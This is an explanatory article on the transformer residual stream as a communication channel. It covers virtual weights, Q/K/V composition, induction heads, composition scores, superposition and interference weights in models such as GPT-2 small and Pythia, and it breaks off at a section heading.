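# The residual stream as a communication channel in transformers

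## What the residual stream is and how newcomers are taught to think about it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and described it as a channel through which layers communicate. They worked at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow.

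### The parts in order

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because larger successors such as GPT-3 and PaLM have essentially the same architecture. Nanda gives its dimensions in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. Common strings are single tokens, while rare ones are split into several (five for "antidisestablishmentarianism"). The embedding is a lookup table that gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector, from another table, that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum of the two vectors is the initial state of the residual stream at that position. The stream's width, usually called d_model in code, is therefore 768.

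Twelve blocks follow, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, an old name for a simple network).

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another, and each attention layer has twelve of them. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position, each a vector of 64 numbers. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix expands the 64-number average into a 768-number vector, which the head adds to the stream at the position being updated.

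MLP layers work on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and passes that number through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its output weights by the result and adds the product to the stream.

Nanda illustrates the division of labour with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Early layers would combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" at the position of "Tower" and look up the tower's location, probably in the MLPs. At the position of "in", an attention head's query would match the last token of a proper noun, so the head would attend mostly to "Tower" and copy the location to the position of "in". The example is hypothetical, and Nanda points out that a cruder mechanism could give the same answer by separately making place names more likely after "in" and "Paris" more likely whenever "Eiffel" has appeared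 earlier.

Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The layer receives this rescaled copy, and the stream itself continues as it was. (The original transformer normalised after each addition instead, as did BERT, an early language model from Google, so there the stream itself changed size at every layer.)

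After the last block, the model applies one more normalisation and then the unembedding, a matrix that converts the 768 numbers into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### A separate sum at each position

Let $x_n$ be the state of the stream after $n$ layers, with attention and MLP layers counted separately and each layer's normalisation included in the layer. Then

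$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \mathrm{layer}_{n+1}(x_n)$$

and applying the rule from bottom to top gives

$$x_N = x_0 + \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathrm{layer}_{n+1}(x_n).$$

For GPT-2 small, $N$ is 24, so the final state is the sum of 26 vectors: the token embedding, the position vector, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs.

Each attention layer's contribution to the sum can be split further, into one part per head. In the standard description, the layer stacks the results of all its heads end to end and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. Programmers prefer the stacked form because it runs faster, but the sum is better for understanding the model because it shows what each head contributes. With twelve layers of twelve heads, it gives 144 attention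 outputs instead of twelve.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the sum to the model's prediction. The unembedding is linear, so applying it to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Leaving the final normalisation aside, each head and each MLP layer therefore makes its own direct contribution to the logit of "Paris", and a researcher can compute these contributions separately and compare them.

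The simplest transformer has no layers. Its embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a full model, this direct path is still one term in the sum, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps with pairs like this one, which general grammatical rules don't cover.

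Every token position has its own residual stream, though diagrams with a single vertical line labelled "residual stream" can hide this. A prompt of five tokens has five streams. The model applies the same weights to each and makes a next-token prediction at each. Heads in GPT-2 attend only to their own position and earlier ones, so the stream at position $k$ depends only on the first $k$ tokens. The stream at "in" starts out with no information about the Eiffel Tower, and an attention head has to bring in any that it later holds.

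### The claim of 2021

Elhage and colleagues interpret the residual stream as a communication channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". Both claims follow from the architecture, because the stream only accumulates what is added to it and a layer has no other input. The third layer's output can therefore affect the ninth layer only through the stream. Because the stream is a sum, one can also multiply the weights of two distant layers together and treat the product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, as a direct connection between them.

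The additive design is older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, whose LSTMs and highway networks carried information forward through many steps or layers, and then to residual networks (ResNets), which made it widespread. They note that ResNets apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself, or whenever a layer accesses it, whereas a transformer's stream is linear apart from layer normalisation.

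Researchers had usually called these vectors embeddings, even deep inside the network. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses "residual stream" instead, partly to stress that layers add to the vectors, and partly because "embedding" implies a representation of one particular token. The paper suggests that the stream often sets aside room for information about other tokens too. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the stream at "in" might hold the tower's location.

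*Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes from the Bau lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits the 2021 paper with introducing the idea. But the paper itself says that many of its observations were implicit or explicit in earlier work, and presents its contribution as using this way of thinking for reverse engineering.

The article's contribution statement partly explains where the channel picture came from. Chris Olah led the project, developed the foundational ideas and drafted the article. Nelson Elhage found evidence of neurons that seemed to manage the stream like memory, clearing out what other layers had written. This finding informed the communication-channel framing, since a neuron that erases another layer's output is easiest to explain if the two share a limited medium. Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and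 heads. Neel Nanda improved the group's understanding of how heads combine and made "major pedagogical improvements" to the draft.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies very small models, with at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and no MLP layers. The paper calls the neglect of MLP layers a major weakness and reports much less success in understanding them. Elhage's evidence about MLP neurons must have come from other models, since these have none, and the paper does say that experiments on large models informed the framework.

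Only part of the claim therefore needs experimental support. All traffic between layers passes through the stream, even in an untrained model with random weights. Experiments are needed to show whether training leads one layer to write something to the stream that a later layer uses. The paper's best evidence is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Neel Nanda" has appeared once, the head raises the logit of "Nanda" the next time "Neel" appears. It finds the right position to attend to by using information from a head in the layer below, which has already written the preceding token's identity into each position's stream. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda reported finding induction heads in basically every model examined, up to 70 billion parameters. So at least one case of such communication occurs in large models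 as well as toy ones.

### How teachers present it

Much of the teaching material comes from Nanda. When the podcast AXRP interviewed him, he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and producing resources for the field. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours. His first video walkthrough of a paper was a three-hour recording on the 2021 paper, which he considered "a really good paper that most people don't understand". He told The Inside View that several people said they hadn't understood the paper at all until they watched the video.

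Nanda's glossary calls the residual stream the central object of a transformer and compares it to shared memory, or shared bandwidth. The stream is the only route between layers, so anything a later layer will need has to fit in it. Most machine-learning courses instead describe each layer as passing its output to the next, with a "skip connection" that lets the input bypass the layer. The two descriptions are algebraically identical, but Nanda finds the second less helpful because in practice the skip connection conveys far more information than any single layer's output, and because what a layer writes is often used only two or more layers later.

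The first reason is plausible because, late in GPT-2 small, the skip connection carries the sum of more than twenty vectors, and the layer beside it adds one more. The second reason is more important for research. Someone who thinks each layer passes its output only to the next will look for the effect of layer 4 in layer 5 and may miss it in layer 9.

Loftus and colleagues' notes describe attention as communication "between residual stream tokens", meaning between positions, whereas Elhage and colleagues used "communication" to mean communication between layers. Both usages are correct, but a newcomer could easily confuse them. The stream carries information up through the layers at one position, and attention heads carry it from one position to another.

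A later course from the same lab, Northeastern's *Week 1*, begins with a grid that has tokens along one side, layers along the other, and a vector in every cell. Students then learn that attention heads and MLP layers read from and write to the stream, and soon apply the unembedding to intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the top predictions are, in order, "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". The instructors ask students what further experiments would be needed to turn such an observation into a scientific claim. The three required readings include the primer by Ferrando and colleagues, which adopts what it calls the residual stream perspective from the start. The 2021 paper is a supplementary reading, with the note "Dense but foundational."

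The course also simplifies the update rule by making the attention and MLP outputs both depend on the same earlier state. In GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the stream after attention has written to it, so it can use information that a head in the same block has brought in. Under the simplified rule, no MLP layer could use that information until the next block.

Other courses have students build a transformer first. In *Unit 2* from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, students build, train and sample from a transformer before they are introduced to induction heads and TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for inspecting a model's internal states. Students who have written the code that adds each layer's output to the residual stream are unlikely to think that layers overwrite one another.

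*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) is written for people who set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out a chosen algorithm. It compares the residual stream to a straight-line program, one without loops or branches, in which each line sets a new variable that every later line can use. The comparison requires each layer to write only to coordinates that are still zero, which is reasonable when nobody needs to keep the width small. In trained models, however, the width is limited. The twelve heads in one attention layer of GPT-2 small produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, as many as the stream has dimensions, so a single layer with every head at full capacity would use up all the fresh coordinates. The comparison is a good introduction to how later layers can use the output of all earlier ones, but a poor guide to where a trained model stores information.

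By 2026 the framing had become standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey by researchers at Oxford, MIT, Anthropic and more than a dozen other institutions, defines the stream as "the shared communication channel through which transformer components exchange information". The definition appears among the field's foundational concepts, in a chapter that avoids committing to any hypothesis about how models represent things. The contested hypotheses come in the next chapter. Treating the definition as foundational fits the equations, which the survey derives in the same form as above. However, "exchange information" goes slightly further than the equations, because it implies that one component uses what another has added, and this has to be shown case by case.

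Most of these authors say openly what they have simplified:

| Source | Layer normalisation | Other simplifications |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ignore it, since it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling" | No MLP layers in most of the paper; no biases (constant offsets) |
| Nanda | Describes every step, then ignores it in the formula for the path from embedding to unembedding | Takes GPT-2 as the pattern for all variants |
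| Ferrando and colleagues | Describe it, then fold it into the next layer's weights by treating the standard deviation as constant | No biases; focus on GPT-style models |
| Loftus and colleagues | "Lightly ignore" it when building intuition | Fold biases into the weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Leave it out of the first definitions and return to it in a later chapter | No output matrix; one head per attention layer |
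| Barez and colleagues | Omit it from the notation, following the 2021 paper | Classical forms of attention and MLP layers only |

Nearly everyone sets layer normalisation aside, and for much the same reason. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned scales and offsets merge into the next layer's weights. Only the division by the standard deviation remains. For a fixed input, this divides the whole vector by a single number, so the terms of the sum keep their proportions. But that number changes from input to input and depends on all the terms at once.

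## How layers write to the stream and read from each other

Every component reads from the residual stream by taking dot products with its input weights, and writes to it by adding a vector built from its output weights. Nanda stresses that reading and writing are not opposites here, unlike loading and saving a file.

A neuron reads from the stream by projecting it onto its input weights $r$. It receives the single number $r \cdot x$, where $x$ is the entire stream at that position. Everything that earlier components added contributes to this number, except the parts perpendicular to $r$. Writing is more restricted, since a neuron can add only multiples of its own output vector, and an attention head in GPT-2 small can add only vectors from a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768 dimensions. A component's weights therefore determine which directions it can write in, but they can't separate the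 outputs of earlier components that wrote along the same direction. Reading doesn't change the stream, so information disappears only if some component adds its negative.

### Virtual weights

Suppose an early layer has activations $a$ and writes $W_{\text{out}}\,a$. A later layer starts by computing $W_{\text{in}}\,x$. Because $x$ is a sum, the result is a sum too:

$$W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{in}}\left(x_0 + \dots + W_{\text{out}}\,a + \dots\right) = W_{\text{in}}\,x_0 + \dots + \left(W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}\right) a + \dots$$

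The product in the last bracket is the matrix of virtual weights. For two MLP layers in GPT-2 small, it is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix in which each entry is the dot product of one earlier neuron's output weights with one later neuron's input weights. It doesn't include the weights of the layers in between, so layer 1 connects to layer 11 in the same way it connects to layer 2. An intermediate layer may write something that cancels the early layer's output, but that is a separate term in the sum.

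Multiplying an earlier layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights ignores the division in layer normalisation. The product also applies only up to the later neuron's nonlinear function, so a chain of MLP layers can't be reduced to one matrix. Some entries in the product will reflect only chance overlap between unrelated directions, which the stream's limited width forces.

Virtual weights also have the advantage of not depending on the choice of axes for the stream. If one rotates the stream's axes and rotates every matrix that touches the stream to match, the model behaves identically. The rotation changes the coordinates of $x$ but leaves the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ the same. Elhage and colleagues decided that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study" and preferred to multiply out the weights on either side of it.

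### A worked example, and splitting a logit by writer

A toy model has a three-dimensional stream and a single token position. The embedding is (1, 0, 0). Neuron A responds to it and adds (0, 1, 1), so the stream becomes (1, 1, 1). Neuron B, in a later layer, has input weights (0, 2, −1), so it reads 0·1 + 2·1 − 1·1 = 1, all of which comes from neuron A's output. Neuron B's nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so its activation is 1. Its output weights are (0, −1, 0), so it adds (0, −1, 0) to the stream, which ends as (1, 0, 1). For one token, the unembedding direction is (1, 1, 0), which gives a logit of 1.

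| Writer | Vector it adds | What neuron B reads from it | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron A | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | (0, −1, 0) | (B itself) | −1 |
| Total | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The last column is an example of direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from each component that writes to the stream. This split is possible because the unembedding is linear. Each contribution is the dot product of the vector the component writes with the token's unembedding direction.

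Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logit, while ablation also includes its indirect effects through later components, so a component can appear important by one method and not the other. Neuron A contributes 1 directly, but removing it leaves the logit at 1, because neuron B then reads 0 and adds nothing. A's direct effect and its indirect effect through B cancel. Removing neuron B instead raises the logit to 2.

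In real models, Nanda recommends applying the method to the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". A single logit is partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. Taking the difference also removes effects that make place names in general more likely. Averaging with a mirrored prompt, in which "Rome" is correct, removes any constant bias toward the more common city.

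### The three inputs of an attention head

A neuron has one input, while an attention head has three: its query, keys and values. Together with the output matrix this makes four weight matrices, but they act only in two pairs. With $x_i$ the stream at the position being updated and $x_j$ the stream at another position,

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

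where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights that softmax produces from the scores (up to a constant scaling). The first matrix determines where the head attends, and the second determines what it copies from there.

An earlier component can therefore affect a head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Nanda's Eiffel Tower example contains two of them. The head attends to "Tower" because its key at that position uses an earlier component's output (K-composition), and its value carries a location to "in" that an earlier component also produced (V-composition). The longer prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in" adds Q-composition. An earlier component detects "located" and writes to the stream at "in" that a location should follow, and the head's query uses this to determine what the head attends to.

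Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so in a trivial sense each component composes with every earlier one. Nanda uses "composition" only for the part of the input that makes a difference, and admits that this is fuzzy.

Unlike Q- and K-composition, V-composition makes a pair of heads act like one new head. The new head's attention pattern is the product of the pair's attention patterns, and its $W_{OV}$ is the product of their $W_{OV}$ matrices. If one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, the pair can fetch the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues call such pairs virtual attention heads. To test how much these pairs matter, they recorded a two-layer model's attention patterns, held them fixed, and reran the model while limiting how many heads a signal could pass through in succession. The paths through two heads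 improved the model's predictions only a little. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Induction heads, step by step

K-composition mattered most in that two-layer model because it makes induction heads possible. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, later, "Harry" again.

1. At the position of "Potter", a head in the first layer attends to the token just before. This previous-token head works from position alone, and it would do the same for any pair of words. It writes to the stream at "Potter" that the preceding token was "Harry".
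2. At the second "Harry", the induction head forms a query from the current token's identity. Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head writes. The query matches the key at "Potter", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's value reads something else from the same stream, namely the identity of the token "Potter" itself. The head copies this to the second "Harry", where it raises the logit of "Potter".

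No head in the first layer can find the position after an earlier "Harry", because the stream at "Potter" initially holds only that token's identity and position, and an attention score depends only on the streams at two positions.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also fitted the account. The relevant matrix products had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that match a token with itself or copy it, though the researchers warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying.

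Q-composition provides at least one other way to get the same behaviour. In a model such as GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream, a first head can attend from the second "Harry" to the first and copy its position. A later head can then shift that position by one in its query and attend to "Potter". Seeing a model continue repeated text therefore doesn't reveal which part of the stream carried the information. Finding out requires examining the weights or intervening on the model.

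### A score for composition, and a bug

To measure how strongly head $h_2$ reads through its keys what head $h_1$ writes, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the virtual weights by the sizes of the two matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the V-composition score uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ instead. Because random matrices also score above zero, the researchers subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes.

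"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" originally included a diagram of its two-layer model that showed only K-composition, and only from one first-layer head, the previous-token head. The paper concluded that most heads took part in no substantive composition. A later correction reported a bug in the library written to speed up the calculation. The code cyclically reordered a product of matrices before computing its Frobenius norm. This reordering preserves the trace and non-zero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. By accident, the faulty formula measured how far an induction head's query draws on the subspace that the previous-token head writes to. An induction head needs its query to do this, so the formula responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

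The corrected diagram shows more composition than the first one. It still shows the link from the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other diagram, and the account of induction still holds, though composition in a small model now looks less rare and tidy than it did in the first diagram.

### Narrow channels in GPT-2 small

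The score worked less well on a real language model. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to a circuit that Redwood Research had already traced in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to a mover head. The mover head, which would otherwise copy either name, then attends less to "John". Experiments had shown that these heads interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

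Merullo and colleagues suspected that the signal occupied a small part of each matrix and was obscured by the rest. They used the singular value decomposition to split each head's $W_{OV}$ into 64 pieces, each reading along one direction and writing along one direction, and scored the pieces separately. In one inhibition head, a single piece scored five standard deviations above the mean. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern, and the duplicate-token head communicated with them mainly through two pieces. The channels were therefore one- or two-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional stream.

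Deleting the top-scoring piece of one inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. Replacing a head's output with a multiple of that piece's output direction suppressed one of the two name positions when the multiple was positive and the other when it was negative, whatever the names were. The channel therefore seems to carry a name's position, first or second, rather than the name itself.

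Editing a subspace can give misleading results because it may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers swapped the channel's contents between minimally different prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits but changed the answer in only 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this purpose changed the answer in 45%. The channel is therefore a main route for the signal, but probably not the only one.

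The same method found no such narrow channel in the K-composition of induction heads, the standard example of communication through the stream. Narrow channels exist in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues found a similar one in Pythia-160m, but their results don't show that heads generally communicate this way. The study also started with heads whose roles were already known.

### A map of every possible connection

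In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every possible pair of writer and reader without choosing a behaviour first. The pairs include the neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding as well as the attention heads. The study covers seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small alone has about 630 million pairs.

The score is the composition score under a new name, the coupling coefficient $C$, extended to matrices of any shape. Wang shows that its square is a weighted average,

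$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2 \theta_{k\ell},$$

where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the reader's $k$-th input direction and the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ are the shares of squared weight that each matrix puts on them. For two neurons, $C$ is simply the cosine of the angle between output and input weights, ignoring its sign. If one side points in a random direction, the mean of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. This holds for every kind of pair, so a single chance level serves for all of them.

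In trained models, 70–89% of each model's head pairs score more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition, compared with about 5% before training. Many of these pairs score below chance. In GPT-2 small, 65% of pairs score below chance for V-composition, meaning that the later head's values carry little of what the earlier head writes. In the Pythia models, the high scores appear within the first thousand training steps, and most of the low scores appear later.

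These percentages are measured against random orientation, which is a weak standard because Wang expects trained weights to differ from it. To pick out individual links, Wang compares each pair with others of the same kind at the same distance in layers, which keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidates in GPT-2 small. Among these, the previous-token head is the strongest K-composition writer into all five induction heads, so the score that looked like noise to Merullo and colleagues can recover a known circuit once calibrated. Only 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers are linked, compared with more than 11% of pairs nine or more layers apart.

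The Pythia models pose a further problem because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys relative to each other by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens. Merullo and colleagues considered this an obstacle to computing Q- and K-composition scores, since no single $W_{QK}$ describes the head. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so for these models those scores are exact only when a token attends to itself.

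More fundamentally, weights show which channels are possible, not which signals pass through them. Wang lists this as the study's first limitation, saying that the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". In the three-dimensional example, $C^2$ for neurons A and B is 0.1, well below the chance level of 1/3, yet everything B read came from A. Conversely, a pair with a high score transmits nothing on a text where the writer stays inactive. As one piece of evidence about traffic, Wang reports that strongly coupled neurons in GPT-2 small tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

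Ablation gives a more direct test. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the linked heads of GPT-2 small into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Wang fixed the output of each of those 30 heads at its average and measured how much better the model predicted a block of random tokens the second time it appeared. This improvement, a measure of in-context copying, fell by 94.7%. Ablating random sets of 30 heads, spread over the layers in the same way, reduced it by a median of 1.9%. The induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community also included heads that contribute to copying but whose attention patterns didn't reveal it.

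The result is strong for GPT-2 small and nearly as strong for GPT-2-medium (93.4%, against 2.0% for random sets). The controls are weaker in the other models. In GPT-Neo, random sets matched by layer destroyed 97.1% of copying, about as much as the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and the layer-matched controls had to reuse half of them. GPT-2-large has a similar problem, since its community has 184 heads and the controls alone destroyed over 20% of copying.

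Wang also looked for directions in the stream that matter to the whole model. The method ranks directions by how strongly all the heads and embeddings together read or write along them, takes the top ten, and keeps the two that carry the most information about position compared with information about token identity. Deleting these two directions before every layer removed 82–96% of copying in six models. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text, and with deleting random directions. Figures in nats are the rise in loss on ordinary text.

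| Model | Wang's two directions | Two directions of greatest variation | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 nats | 87.4%, +7.0 nats | 0.2% |
| GPT-2-medium | 82.5%, +3.4 nats | 88.5%, +7.7 nats | 1.3% |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8%, +1.3 nats | 86.6%, +3.4 nats | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 nats | 42.0%, +3.8 nats | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 nats | 78.0%, +7.2 nats | 0.2% |
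| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 nats | 84.5%, +8.2 nats | 0.2% |

GPT-Neo is missing because deleting two random directions already removed 60–98% of its copying.

A rise of 8 nats means the probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 3,000 on average. The deletion therefore broke the Pythia models' prediction of ordinary text as well as their copying, so their results are poor evidence for a channel specific to induction. The evidence is better for GPT-2 small, whose loss barely moved on the first, unpredictable block of random tokens (from 12.6 to 12.8 nats) but rose from 0.25 to 11.9 on the repeat. However, its loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6 nats, a fivefold drop in probability, so these two dimensions must carry more than the information used for copying.

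## Superposition and the limited capacity of the stream

Far more components use the residual stream than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so the layers below contain 100 neurons per dimension that write to the same vector, and the layers above contain another 100 per dimension that read from it. Even GPT-2 small, with twelve MLP layers, has 24 neurons per dimension on each side of its midpoint.

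Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings and the unembedding lie mostly in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves some room for other information. Even so, Nanda argues that a model with a 768-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens almost has to represent more features than the stream has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Python code", and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in the stream.

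This crowding is called superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. A component that reads along one feature's direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. This error is called interference.

### Two features on one axis

Nanda's simplest example puts two features on a single axis, one in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction. Each is present 1% of the time. Two neurons read the axis with opposite signs, and each outputs zero when its input is negative. If the features occur independently and with equal strength, there are four cases:

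| Features present | How often | Value on the axis | Neuron reading A | Neuron reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement saves the model a dimension. It is useful about 2% of the time and fails 0.01% of the time, when the two features cancel. Features that often occur together would cancel far more often, and in Anthropic's toy models such features tend to have directions closer to perpendicular.

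The example depends on the neurons' cutoff at zero. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that as the two features become rarer, readers with this cutoff recover almost all of the variance in each. A purely linear reader always misses at least half. Attention heads compute their values linearly, so a head that copies A from this axis also copies B with its sign, and a later neuron has to separate them.

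With many features, how they are read matters even more. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. A search for the sparsest set of features that explains the vector can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number. But a transformer layer reads with dot products and does not run such a search, so the second result shows how much the stream could hold rather than how much the next layer can easily read.

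Nanda distinguishes storing features in superposition, as the stream does, from computing in superposition, where a set of neurons does calculations for more features than there are neurons. With storage, the only error in reading a feature comes from other features that overlap with it. With computation, when several features drive the same neuron, a change in one alters the neuron's response to the rest. Nanda left open which is harder for a model. A theoretical result from Shi and colleagues suggests that computing is harder. For certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

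### Weights between features that have nothing to do with each other

Superposition affects the virtual weights as well as the stream's contents. Even if a researcher knew every feature's direction, most of the virtual weights between features would be non-zero because the directions overlap, including weights between features that never usefully interact. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They are real connections in the model, but they either don't help its predictions or make them worse.

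Olah and colleagues' first toy model passes 100 features, each present 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions and learns to reproduce its input. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. To identify the useful weights, they considered how much removing each virtual weight changes the loss (the model's prediction error). They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

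In a more complex toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights had similar sizes, so researchers could not remove the interference just by ignoring small weights. Anthropic had earlier seen the same overlap in the weights of a base64 text feature in a one-layer language model. The toy evidence is tentative, since Olah and colleagues could not get the pattern to persist when they trained the model to convergence, and they asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

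Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference weights in a transformer trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. Because it has no layer normalisation, the virtual weights are exact. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, which approximates the layer's output using features that are easier to interpret, and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in total.

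When the model reaches "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", it correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the output can only increase the training loss. Errors in the transcoder can't explain the weight, because the connection runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding.

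Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contribution to each logit, and the variance is weighted by the model's output probabilities $p$. Raising the logit of a token whose probability is close to zero hardly changes this variance. The "utions" weight is large, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the token's probability. "E" ranks second by effectiveness, after "T".

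Some large weights are helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a researcher can't tell from size alone whether a weight is helpful or misleading. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. It suspected interference but had no further evidence for it.

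Removing the least effective 70% of the tiny model's virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The weights that remain are still far too many for a short description of the model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies many more helpful virtual weights than the original model has parameters. Most of them help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that filtering out interference won't be enough and that a readable description needs a better choice of features.

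### Components that delete

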